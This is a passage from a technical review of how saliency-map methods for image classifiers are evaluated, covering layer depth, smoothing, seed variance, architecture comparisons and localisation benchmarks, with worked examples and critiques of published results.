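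The 2022 paper tested VGG11 and ResNet18. The extended version, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, covers seven CNNs, adding VGG19, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. The main results were similar for all seven:

- Integrated Gradients and gradient times input localised poorly at the pixels in the grid pointing game and improved steadily with depth. At the last layer they were comparable to Grad-CAM.
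- Grad-CAM localised well only near the last layer.
- On DiFull, gradient methods were nearly perfect at every layer, because the gradient of a disconnected photograph is zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class, because it averages the gradient over all positions.
- RISE was inconsistent at every layer, since pixels that share a random mask with the target also get credit.

The networks' architecture partly explains the agreement at the last layer. Five of the seven networks apply global average pooling directly after that layer. If a single linear layer follows the pooling, as in the ResNets, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both give the class activation map described earlier, and Grad-CAM gives its positive part. The score counts only positive saliency, so the three methods must then score almost the same. Only the two VGG networks,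 which have several layers after the last convolution, provide independent evidence that the methods agree.

The improvement with depth is also ambiguous. Late features distinguish classes better, but a late map explains less of the network and has a coarser grid. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much of the network a map explains and how easy it is to use. They also point out that DiFull doesn't test whether the saliency is right within the correct photograph, so passing it is necessary but not sufficient for a correct map.

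### LRP and smoothing

One version of LRP scored highly at every layer, but its scores depended on its rule for negative contributions. The gamma rule multiplies positive contributions by $1+\gamma$ before dividing the relevance among the inputs. In the earlier example, a unit has relevance 10 and its inputs contribute 4, −1 and 2.

| Rule | Relevance of the three inputs |
|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0$ | 8, −2, 4 |
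| $\gamma = 0.25$ | 7.7, −1.5, 3.8 |
| Positive contributions only | 6.7, 0, 3.3 |

Rao and colleagues found that LRP localised poorly with $\gamma$ up to 0.01, especially at the pixels, and well with higher values. When only positive contributions count, every unit passes its relevance down without changing its sign, so a photograph that gets positive relevance at the last layer tends to keep it down to the pixels. The good localisation at early layers therefore largely comes from the last layer, and the map leaves out the negative contributions in between.

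They also built a network in which this rule fails DiFull completely. It has two extra units that collect the activations of the disconnected photographs and whose contributions cancel out. Suppose the real evidence contributes 2 and the extra units contribute 98 and −98. The output is still 2, but a rule that counts only positive contributions gives 98% of the relevance to photographs that have no influence on the output.

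Smoothing made early maps look more like late ones. Rao and colleagues blurred maps computed at the pixels with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each score with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. A simple example with two photographs side by side shows why this can help:

| | Target photograph | Other photograph | Target's share of positive saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel scores | 5, −4, 5, −4 | 4, −5, 4, −5 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
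| Averaged within each photograph | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The target photograph raises the logit overall and the other lowers it. The localisation score ignores negative values, so it hardly reflects this difference until neighbouring positive and negative scores cancel. In a piecewise linear network without bias terms, the gradient-times-input scores of all the pixels that feed a unit add up to the unit's output, and blurring approximates such a local sum.

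Smoothing Integrated Gradients raised the rank correlation across images between its localisation scores and those of last-layer Grad-CAM from 0.30 to 0.78 for VGG19 and from 0.16 to 0.48 for ResNet152. After smoothing, the two methods tend to succeed and fail on the same grids. Their maps can still differ, because two maps can both put 90% of their saliency in the correct photograph and highlight different parts of it.

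The best kernel for VGG19 was 129 pixels wide, on grids of 448 by 448 pixels. A blur that wide would erase any detail about individual threads in a photograph of cloth. Song and colleagues found with removal tests that blurring can also improve a score without adding information about the model.

Smoothing gradient-times-input maps worked well for VGG19 but hardly helped for ResNet152. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause, because it centres the activations between layers. An input's contribution then changes sign depending on whether it is above or below average, and much of the evidence ends up in constant terms that gradient times input leaves out. When they repeated the test on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, the benefit disappeared. Smoothing still improved Integrated Gradients on ResNet18, so the same blur can help one method and not another on the same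 network.

### Which layer is best

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, computed maps at several depths and scored them with the ordinary pointing game on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with marked objects. They also combined the maps $m_j$ from different layers, either as a weighted sum or as a weighted product:

$$M = \sum_j \gamma_j m_j \qquad\text{or}\qquad M = \prod_j m_j^{\gamma_j}$$

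They tried equal weights, weights that increase with depth, and weights based on either how much each layer's features vary between images or how well a linear classifier can predict the class from those features. The table shows the percentage of hits for five of their nine methods. Their own method, Selective NormGrad, multiplies gradients by activations, keeps the positive products and measures their overall size at each position.

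| Method | ResNet-50, best layer | ResNet-50, best combination | VGG-16, best layer | VGG-16, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 90.2 (last) | 91.2 | 86.4 (last) | 86.9 |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 (last) | 88.7 | 86.0 (last) | 86.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 (last) | 90.5 | 86.6 (last) | 80.6 |
| Gradient | 83.9 (second stage of four) | 83.3 | 86.6 (last) | 82.7 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 82.3 (third stage) | 81.0 | 75.8 (pixels) | 74.4 |

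Combining layers helped on both networks only for gradient times input and selective NormGrad, and the gains were small and depended on how the layers were weighted. On VGG-16, with weights based on feature variation, both methods scored about 3 to 4 points below their best single layer. In Rebuffi and colleagues' results, the earliest layer was best only for Guided Backpropagation on VGG-16, although they say it was never the best.

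Grad-CAM did worse than always pointing at the centre of the image at most of the earlier layers of ResNet-50. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to the way Grad-CAM averages the gradient across positions. Suppose an early channel has an activation of 1 on both a dog and a cat, and the gradient of the "dog" logit is 1 at the dog and −1 at the cat. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM's map is blank, while gradient times input gives 1 at the dog and −1 at the cat. Averaging does less harm at the last layer because separate channels are more likely to respond to dogs and cats.

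Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, avoid the averaging. Their method uses the gradient at each position and sets negative gradients to zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \max\Big(0, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big) A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In the example, this gives 1 at the dog and 0 at the cat. Jiang and colleagues merge coarse maps from late layers with finer ones from early layers, and list defect localisation as one application. However, LayerCAM ignores evidence against the class. If two channels at the same position contribute 5 and −5, it gives that position a score of 5, while gradient times input gives 0. In Rao and colleagues' tests, LayerCAM was nearly perfect on DiFull, but its pixel-level maps in the grid pointing game were weak and noisy.

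The best layer also depends on the score. Su and Luo varied how many of ViT-B/16's 12 layers BiCAM adds together, counting back from the last. The table gives the maps' intersection over union with the marked object and the removal score described earlier.

| Layers used | Overlap with object | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 0.149 | 0.350 |
| Last 4 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| Last 8 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
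| All 12 | 0.284 | 0.475 |

They chose eight layers and attributed the lower overlap when using all 12 to noise from the early layers. But adding those layers slightly improved the removal score, so the apparent noise in the localisation test may partly reflect what the model uses.

How well a last-layer map scores also depends on the task. Mundhenk and colleagues scored each position by the size and variation of its activations, then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of cells in a layer and fine-tuned the rest of the network. If the map is good, accuracy should fall well below the level reached with randomly chosen cells. At the last layer of ResNet-50, it fell by 45 percentage points on ImageNet, 27 on Places and 18 on a task of counting cars in aerial images. They conclude that last-layer maps score better when the evidence is concentrated in one place. A last-layer map that works well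 on photographs of objects may therefore look much less useful on a texture.

In early layers, the problem was instead that keeping the top-ranked positions worked less well than keeping random ones. On ImageNet, keeping the top 2.5% of positions in the first layer tested gave 56.6% accuracy, while keeping random positions gave 66.4%. Random positions are scattered across the whole image, which would be an even greater advantage on images of cloth.

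### Choosing the detail on purpose

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, treat the layer as a setting to choose according to the question. They run LRP backwards to a cut-off layer, then divide each unit's relevance evenly over its receptive field. This is more cautious than ordinary enlargement, which puts the score on a small block in the middle of that field. But at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, dividing relevance this way would spread each score over most of the image.

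Bach and colleagues compared a CNN with an older type of classifier that summarises small hand-designed features, using photographs from PASCAL VOC. The coarse maps showed roughly which area each classifier relied on, while the finer maps showed local cues. In a picture of a dog in snow, the older classifier reacted strongly to black pebbles that resembled eyes. They suggest using a coarse map to find suspicious tissue on a medical slide and a fine one to check what the classifier responded to there. Their evidence consists of example images, and they did not measure whether either kind of map was correct.

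### Checkerboards in tissue maps

Gradient maps from inner layers often show a regular grid pattern that has nothing to do with the image. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, trace it to convolutions that shrink the grid by moving two cells at a time. Take a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, and add up its outputs. Each input cell meets exactly one of the four weights, so the gradient simply repeats the filter:

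$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

On a photograph of woven cloth, this checkerboard pattern could easily be mistaken for the weave. At a layer with 8-pixel cells, it repeats every 16 pixels. Enlarging the photograph by half and recomputing the map can distinguish the two, because a pattern caused by the threads would grow with them while the checkerboard would keep its spacing.

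Herdt and colleagues tested three ways to remove the pattern:

- **Changing the backward pass.** They shift the gradient by one cell in each direction and average the four versions. The network's predictions stay the same.
- **Changing the forward pass.** They average over shifted inputs instead. This reduced the accuracy of a ResNet34 on ImageNet from 73.3% to 53.3%.
- **Training replacement layers.** They replace each shrinking convolution with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth reduction in size, trained to imitate the original. Accuracy fell only to 73.1%.

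For DeepLIFT maps, these methods reduced the variation between neighbouring cells by an average of 14%, 17% and 11%, respectively. With the replacement layers, the insertion score at inner layers improved by about 2%, but the deletion score worsened by about 12%. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network actually relies on some positions more than others because of the way it skips cells. In the example above, the gradient is correct, since raising a cell marked −1 lowers the sum. Removing the checkerboard makes the map easier to interpret but also removes a real, if unhelpful, property of the network.

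The smoother maps were useful for images of tumour tissue. One network outlined tumours in microscope images of 1,536 by 1,536 pixels. Its map at the input pixels showed edges and noise. The first-stage map highlighted individual cell nuclei, the second- and third-stage maps highlighted structures formed by nuclei, and the fourth-stage map highlighted the whole tumour. For a network that only classified patches of lymph node tissue, the first-stage map outlined the nuclei and the second-stage map filled them in.

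Herdt and colleagues explicitly assume that the activations stay above the pixels that caused them. In their tests of DeepLIFT on a ResNet-50, the third stage gave the best insertion score and the first gave the best deletion score. This fits the earlier finding that smooth maps do well on insertion and sharp maps on deletion. It also means that neither score can determine which layer to use.

### "Early layers show texture, late layers show objects"

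An inner layer's saliency map adds up the scores of all channels, so it shows where the layer's features matter, not what they respond to. Zeiler and Fergus found that middle layers respond to patterns such as mesh and later layers to whole objects, but that finding describes the features rather than their saliency maps. An early layer's map also reflects every layer above it. If a classifier recognises dogs by their faces, its early map should highlight edges in the face, because those edges contribute to the final answer.

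Resolution alone can produce the expected sequence. A 7 by 7 map of a 224-pixel image can't show a pattern that repeats more often than every 64 pixels, so it will look like a blob whether the network detected a dog or a weave. An early map has enough cells to show individual threads, so it will often look like texture. In the tissue images, each cell of the fourth stage covers 32 by 32 pixels, so its map couldn't have outlined anything much smaller, whatever the network had learned.

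This reading holds only if the difference remains after the early map is averaged down to the late map's grid, and if the late features respond more to objects than to textures. One can test the second condition by changing the images, as Burgert and colleagues did when they disrupted shape and texture separately. In a network trained only to tell fabrics apart, which has no objects to detect, the last layer may well respond only to weaves. The evidence supports the weaker claim that later features generally predict the class better than earlier ones, which Rebuffi and colleagues found using a linear classifier.

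### "The layers agree, so the map is right"

Agreement between layers is evidence only if the maps could have disagreed. With LRP rules that keep only positive contributions, the signs in the early map are determined by those in the late map. In a piecewise linear network without bias terms, gradient-times-input scores add up to the logit at every layer, so equal totals at two layers are also not evidence, though the scores may still be distributed differently.

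Some methods produce nearly the same map for different classes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared the maps for the most likely and the least likely class of each image. For Guided Backpropagation, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer of VGG-16. If such maps also match between layers, the match does little to explain why the network predicted a particular class.

Measuring whether an early and a late map agree requires a baseline for how much they would agree by chance. One could compare an early map of one photograph with a late map of another, at the same resolution, to see how much agreement comes from smooth maps and centred objects. Repeating the comparison with a randomised network would show how much comes from the architecture. Agreement well above both baselines would suggest that the evidence stays in roughly the same place between the two layers. It wouldn't show that the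 highlighted region determines the answer, because the same method could make the same mistake at both depths.

Disagreement between maps doesn't prove an error either. With the filter that moves everything to the left, two maps can highlight different places and both be correct for their own layers. On an evenly woven cloth, both correct maps are nearly flat, so whether they seem to agree depends on the similarity score. If the cloth has a defect, a more direct test is to move the defect elsewhere in the image. The hot spot should move the same distance as the defect in every layer's map. If it doesn't in one of them, that map doesn't reliably show where the evidence is.

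## Comparing maps across retrained copies and different architectures

Researchers also compare saliency maps between models, for example to argue that a vision transformer relies on whole objects and a CNN on details. Two such models usually differ in several ways. The smallest possible difference is between two copies of the same architecture trained on the same images with different random seeds.

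### The same network trained thirty times

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of a ResNet18 that differed only in these random choices. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and every copy reached an accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, they computed the average $\mu$ of the 30 maps and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and compared their overall sizes:

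$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

When this signal-to-noise ratio is below 1, the variation between copies is larger than what the copies have in common. If each copy deviates from the average independently, the cosine similarity of two copies' maps is approximately $\text{SNR}^2/(1+\text{SNR}^2)$. The table includes LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on versions of the image with some segments hidden.

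| Method | SNR | Implied cosine between two copies |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, second stage of four | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

SHAP had the lowest ratio and last-layer Grad-CAM the highest for all three architectures and both datasets in the study. In the worst case, VGG19 on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM reached a ratio of only 0.82.

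Part of Grad-CAM's lead comes from how the ratio works. Like cosine similarity, it counts the overall level of a map without negative scores as agreement, so thirty maps like the cloth's, with unrelated bumps, would have a ratio of about 35. The lead isn't entirely an artefact, because Woerl and colleagues could also see that the Grad-CAM maps varied less. Even so, some copies produced Grad-CAM maps that a person might interpret differently.

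Starting every copy from the same weights raised the ratio for gradient maps only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the images is enough to cause much of the variation. In tests on small networks, wider layers made the maps more stable, while extra depth and nonlinearity made them less stable. Woerl and colleagues computed their gradients from logits, so some of the variation could be a component shared by all the logits, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

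Averaging the maps of 30 copies raises the ratio about 5.5-fold. This helps someone who wants to learn about the images, for example, which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will develop. But for someone checking one particular classifier, differences between the copies' maps may reflect real differences between the models.

Other studies found large differences. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) found that explanations of deep networks changed when the networks were retrained with a new seed, data order or dropout setting, while those of support vector machines, an older type of classifier, stayed highly consistent. Schaffer and colleagues trained vision transformers with three seeds per configuration. In one configuration, maps from the first seed scored the object higher, maps from the second scored the background higher, and maps from the third did neither.

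Some of the variation may come from the saliency method itself. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that many saliency methods are highly sensitive to their own settings, and that even changing the method's random seed can change the map for the same classifier. Average accuracy scores over a dataset didn't reveal this. If a method uses random samples, it therefore makes sense to run it twice on one model before using it to compare two.

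Averages over many images can be stable even when individual maps are not. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by their saliency and correlates the rankings over a dataset. The correlations remained stable when ResNet50 and InceptionV3 were each retrained with new seeds. However, *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports that the overlap between saliency maps and expert annotations on chest X-rays varied substantially across five runs that differed only in their initial weights.

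### Adding a second architecture

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared retraining with a change of architecture. They trained two copies of InceptionV3 and one DenseNet121, both CNNs, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and trained the same set of models to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The three models for each task were about equally accurate.

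They used structural similarity (SSIM) to compare eight saliency methods. XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over regions of the image, was the most stable. The last column below, from another part of the study, gives the average similarity between a single trained InceptionV3's maps of different X-rays.

| Method and task | Same X-ray, two InceptionV3 copies | Same X-ray, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | Different X-rays, one InceptionV3 |
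|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.487 | 0.631 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.754 | 0.646 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.184 | 0.315 |

For XRAI on pneumonia, retraining alone lowered the similarity between maps from 1 to 0.836, and changing the architecture lowered it by another 0.082. Someone who compared only InceptionV3 with DenseNet121 would have attributed the whole difference to the architecture, although about two thirds of it also appears between two separately trained copies of the same network.

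Arun and colleagues judged the scores against 0.5, the midpoint of the SSIM scale, but the last column is a more informative comparison. On pneumothorax, XRAI's maps of the same X-ray from two copies of the model were hardly more similar than its maps of two different X-rays. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad's maps of the same X-ray from two copies were less similar than its maps of different X-rays.

High stability can also mean that a method responds weakly to the model. On pneumothorax, XRAI's maps from a trained InceptionV3 were more similar to those from a fully randomised one (0.814) than to those from a retrained copy (0.643).

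The choice of similarity score may change which method looks most stable. In a shorter study of pneumonia, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used Spearman correlation to compare methods including XRAI, and found that Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar across the two architectures.

### How different should two architectures be?

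Architectures also differ in how much saliency maps vary between retrained copies. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared maps of retinal photographs from five versions of each network, trained on different splits of the data. The median correlations between versions were generally between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception.

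This matters because a noisy architecture will disagree with everything, including itself. Suppose architectures $A$ and $B$ have the same average map, and their copies vary around it independently. If two copies of $A$ have a cosine similarity of $c_{AA}$ and two copies of $B$ have one of $c_{BB}$, the expected similarity between a copy of $A$ and a copy of $B$ is

$$c_{AB} \approx \sqrt{c_{AA}\,c_{BB}}$$

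With 0.8 for $A$ and 0.5 for $B$, this gives 0.63. A measured value of 0.63 would then be no evidence that the architectures rely on different parts of the image, even though it is well below 0.8, but a value of 0.3 would be evidence. The same formula works for the Pearson correlation. Using the formula requires at least two copies of each architecture, and Arun and colleagues had only one DenseNet121.

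### Stable when it should be, different when it should be

*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) measures how each model's saliency maps respond to change, then compares these scores across architectures instead of comparing the maps directly.

- **Consistency** is the average SSIM between the maps before and after a change to the image that leaves the predicted class the same. The changes include flips, small rotations, blur and changes of contrast. If the change moved the image, the map is moved back before the comparison.
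- **Sensitivity** is the average of 1 − SSIM over changes that alter the predicted class. These include comparisons between the finished model and earlier versions saved during training.

The COSE score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

A method that always returned the same map would have perfect consistency but no sensitivity, and would score zero. With values of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 and the harmonic mean is 0.18.

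Daroya and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on two CNNs and two transformers, each with two kinds of pretraining, using five datasets. All seven methods scored higher on average for the transformers, whose maps also looked more coherent. Grad-CAM had the best overall average, 64.7%. The table gives some of the scores for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land cover, which is the closest of the five datasets to a global texture task.

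| Method | ResNet50 (CNN) | ConvNeXt (CNN) | Swin-T (transformer) | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 62.3 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 70.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 46.1 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 68.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.2 | 63.6 | 53.8 | 58.0 |

Much of the gap between the two families comes from ResNet50. ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, is close to Swin-T in the first two rows and beats both transformers in the third. It also beats both with Grad-CAM++ on the other four datasets. Daroya and colleagues suggest that transformers do better because self-attention gives them a global view of the image, but they didn't test this. The models were also pretrained with different self-supervised methods, which makes the effect of architecture harder to isolate.

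COSE assumes that a saliency map should change when the prediction changes. On photographs of birds, Grad-CAM with ResNet50 scored only 44.0%, which Daroya and colleagues attribute to its broad highlights. But if two species differ mainly in their head markings, a correct map would highlight the head for both. The assumption fails completely for cloth, where the correct map is nearly flat whether the prediction is "knitted" or "woven". A correct method there, with a consistency of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.05, would have a COSE score of 9.5%.

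### Thirteen methods on eight models

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues compares how well saliency methods work on different architectures. It covers 13 methods, eight models and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. Eleven of the methods run on all eight models, while the other two, attention rollout and an LRP method for transformers, run only on ViT-B/16.

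The study uses two localisation scores. One is the pointing game, here with a box around each object as the target. The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point is a hit about 60% of the time (61% in the study's own trial). The other, the energy-based pointing game, uses the whole map and the exact outline of the object:

$$\text{share on the object} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{object}} R(p)}{\sum_{p} R(p)}$$

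where $R(p)$ is the saliency at pixel $p$. A random map scores 0.18, the average share of the image that the object covers.

| Model | How it combines positions | Grad-CAM: hits | Grad-CAM: share on object | VarGrad: hits | VarGrad: share on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutions | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention between all patches | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
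| Swin-B | Attention within local windows | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | Attention to a reduced grid | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Local blocks and a sparse global grid | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolutions and attention | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

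EfficientViT-B2 uses linear attention, which replaces the softmax in ordinary attention with a formula that takes less compute. On this model, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the box less often than a random point would.

The two scores match on this failure but differ on the successes. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM hit the box every time, yet only about half its saliency was on the object. A soft blob near the centre of the photograph is enough for a hit. Nishankar and colleagues computed the share of saliency on the object only for the six gradient and Grad-CAM methods, and none exceeded 60%. By this score, VarGrad tied with or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models.

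To measure whether conclusions about methods transfer between models, Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by their hits on each model and correlated the rankings for every pair. The mean rank correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), compared with 0.00 for shuffled rankings. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

So a method's success on a CNN is a poor guide to how it will rank on another architecture. But 1.0 is too high a standard for perfect transfer, because eight of the eleven methods had at least 0.92 hits on ResNet-50 and small differences determine their order. The order might also differ between two trained copies of ResNet-50. How much it would differ is unknown, because the benchmark has only one trained version of each model.

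### Why Grad-CAM might fail on some transformers

Nishankar and colleagues propose that linear attention spreads information so widely that EfficientViT's final features become nearly uniform. On 20 images, the strength of these features varied about half as much across the grid as in Swin-B (coefficient of variation 0.29 versus 0.56). The resulting Grad-CAM maps had sharp peaks in the wrong place.

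Grad-CAM can produce a sharp peak from nearly flat features. Suppose two channels have the values (5.0, 5.1, 5.0) and (5.0, 5.0, 5.1) over three cells, and Grad-CAM gives them weights of 1 and −1. The weighted sum is (0, 0.1, −0.1), which becomes (0, 0.1, 0) when Grad-CAM discards the negative value. The map then has a single bright cell, although the features vary by only 2%.

A global view can't be the whole explanation, though, because ViT-B/16 also combines information from every patch, and Grad-CAM had 0.93 hits on that model. Testing the proposal would require two versions of one model that differ only in the type of attention.

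Grad-CAM++ fails in a different way. It gives each position its own weight, which depends on higher derivatives of the logit:

$$\alpha = \frac{D_2}{2D_2 + T}$$

Here $D_2$ is a second derivative and $T$ is a sum of terms with third derivatives. If $D_2 = 1$, the weight is 10 when $T = -1.9$, 100 when $T = -1.99$ and −100 when $T = -2.01$. A tiny change in the image can therefore change the map greatly. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens under global attention because $T$ then sums terms of different signs from across the image.

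They tested stability by making three small random changes to each image and recording the largest change in the map. On 100 images, Grad-CAM++ had a median of 2.03 on ViT-B/16 and 0.18 on Swin-B. The mean on ViT-B/16 was 18.1, because a few images had values of up to 523. On MaxViT-S, 78 of the 100 maps were constant and therefore useless. These results fit the argument, but PVT-v2 fits less well, because Grad-CAM++ was stable on it even though its attention also reaches across the whole image, in a reduced form.

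The software also affects measured instability. On ViT-B/16, ordinary Grad-CAM had an average instability of 1.94 in the main benchmark and 0.27 in the second test, for which Nishankar and colleagues wrote their own minimal version. They attribute the difference to the implementation and the choice of layer.

### A faithfulness score that could not rank the methods

Localisation scores compare a map with an object, not with the model's behaviour. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also used faithfulness correlation, which works like this:

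1. Choose 224 pixels of the image at random and replace them.
2. Record how much the model's output falls, and add up the saliency of the chosen pixels.
3. Repeat 20 times and compute the correlation between the falls and the sums.

A faithful map should have a high correlation, but every average correlation in the benchmark was between −0.072 and 0.085. A Friedman test, which checks whether some methods consistently rank above others, found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.57). The correlations for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. Correlations computed from twenty pairs of unrelated numbers would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the results look like chance.

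One likely reason is that replacing 224 scattered pixels, less than half a percent of the image, may barely affect the output. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings. On cloth, larger samples might not help, because any two random samples of the same size remove nearly the same amount of evidence.

They also warn that the eight models range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. They ran the methods with a single random seed. They therefore draw conclusions about which methods fail on which models, but not about exactly how badly they fail.

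The paper reports that every score is based on 1,000 images, but some seem to come from about 50. All 33 hit rates for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are even hundredths, which is automatic with 50 images and extremely unlikely with 1,000. The average faithfulness correlations are also much further from zero than chance alone would put them with 1,000 images, when nearly all would be within 0.015. If these scores do come from 50 images, Grad-CAM's hit rate of 0.70 on EfficientViT-B1 has a standard error of about 0.06 and is hard to distinguish from the chance level of 0.61. The result on EfficientViT-B2 is safer, since 50 images can't give a hit rate of 0.55.

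### Do larger models have better maps?

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) studied the effect of size within model families. They used 11 models with 7 to 303 million parameters, five saliency methods and three datasets with outlined regions: X-rays of COVID-19 patients, photographs of pets, and X-rays with pneumothorax. They trained each model with three seeds.

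They used two scores. Relevance rank accuracy takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as there are pixels in the outline, and reports the share that fall inside it. Dual-polarity precision also considers the sign of the saliency. It is the average of two shares, the positive saliency inside the outline and the negative saliency outside it:

$$\text{DPP} = \frac12\left(\frac{\text{positive inside}}{\text{all positive}} + \frac{\text{negative outside}}{\text{all negative}}\right)$$

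Cedro and Chlebus made 90 statistical comparisons between models of different sizes. The largest model in the family was significantly better in 11. In another 31, the difference was significant, but a smaller model did as well or better. The remaining 48 showed no significant difference. Most effects were negligible or small. Pretraining had no consistent advantage either.

These results don't support the idea that larger models have better-localised maps, but most of the maps were so poorly localised that there was little localisation for a larger model to improve. On rank accuracy, a random map scores the share of the image inside the outline. On dual-polarity precision, a uniform positive map scores half that share, not the baseline of zero that Cedro and Chlebus give for methods without negative scores, such as Grad-CAM.

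| Dataset | Rank accuracy: random map | Rank accuracy: all models and methods | DPP: uniform positive map | DPP: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.195–0.377 | 0.091 | 0.097–0.149 |
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.293–0.458 | 0.149 | 0.155–0.225 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.014 | 0.009–0.033 | 0.007 | 0.007–0.010 |

The average scores varied little between seeds. Averages over hundreds of images can agree while the individual maps differ, so this doesn't contradict Woerl and colleagues.

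A random map is easy to beat when the outlined regions tend to be in similar places. Arun and colleagues averaged all the boxes marking pneumonia in their training and validation data, and used that average as the map for every new X-ray. It used neither the X-ray nor the classifier, but it located pneumonia better than seven of the eight saliency methods.

### When the outline is the whole image

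All these localisation scores become uninformative as the evidence fills more of the frame. The table shows the share of saliency that falls on the object for a uniform map and for a map that puts twice as much saliency on each object pixel as on each background pixel.

| Share of the image covered by the object | Uniform map | Twice as much saliency per pixel on the object |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.18 | 0.31 |
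| 60% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

On a close-up of cloth, where the outline covers the whole image, the ordinary pointing game, the energy-based pointing game and rank accuracy all give every map a perfect score. Dual-polarity precision gives 0.5 to every map with some positive saliency, because all of that saliency is inside the outline and no negative saliency can be outside. A benchmark could report perfect localisation for all 13 methods on such images, but the result would give no information about how well they localise.

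Outlining only part of the cloth doesn't solve the problem, because a box around one patch would penalise a correct map for highlighting the rest of the weave. The same problem can arise with X-rays. Arun and colleagues point out that low lung volumes may help a network predict pneumonia, although this evidence lies largely outside the annotated boxes. A low localisation score can therefore mean that the map is wrong, that the model uses other evidence, or that the outline leaves out some of the evidence.

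### Do the models differ, or does the method?

When two models have different maps, they may rely on different evidence, or the saliency method may work differently on each. Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT-B2 looks like the second case, because the model seems to use the object according to two other methods. Occlusion, which measures the model's behaviour directly, produced maps that peaked inside the object's box for 88% of the images. VarGrad's maps did so for 92% and put 57% of their saliency on the object, nearly the same as on ResNet-50.

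Another approach is to make maps with one network and compute their insertion scores on others, as *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) did. Networks of the same type tended to have similar results, and older CNNs formed a separate group from newer ones. Distilled transformers, which are trained to imitate another network's outputs, were closer to the CNNs than other transformers were.

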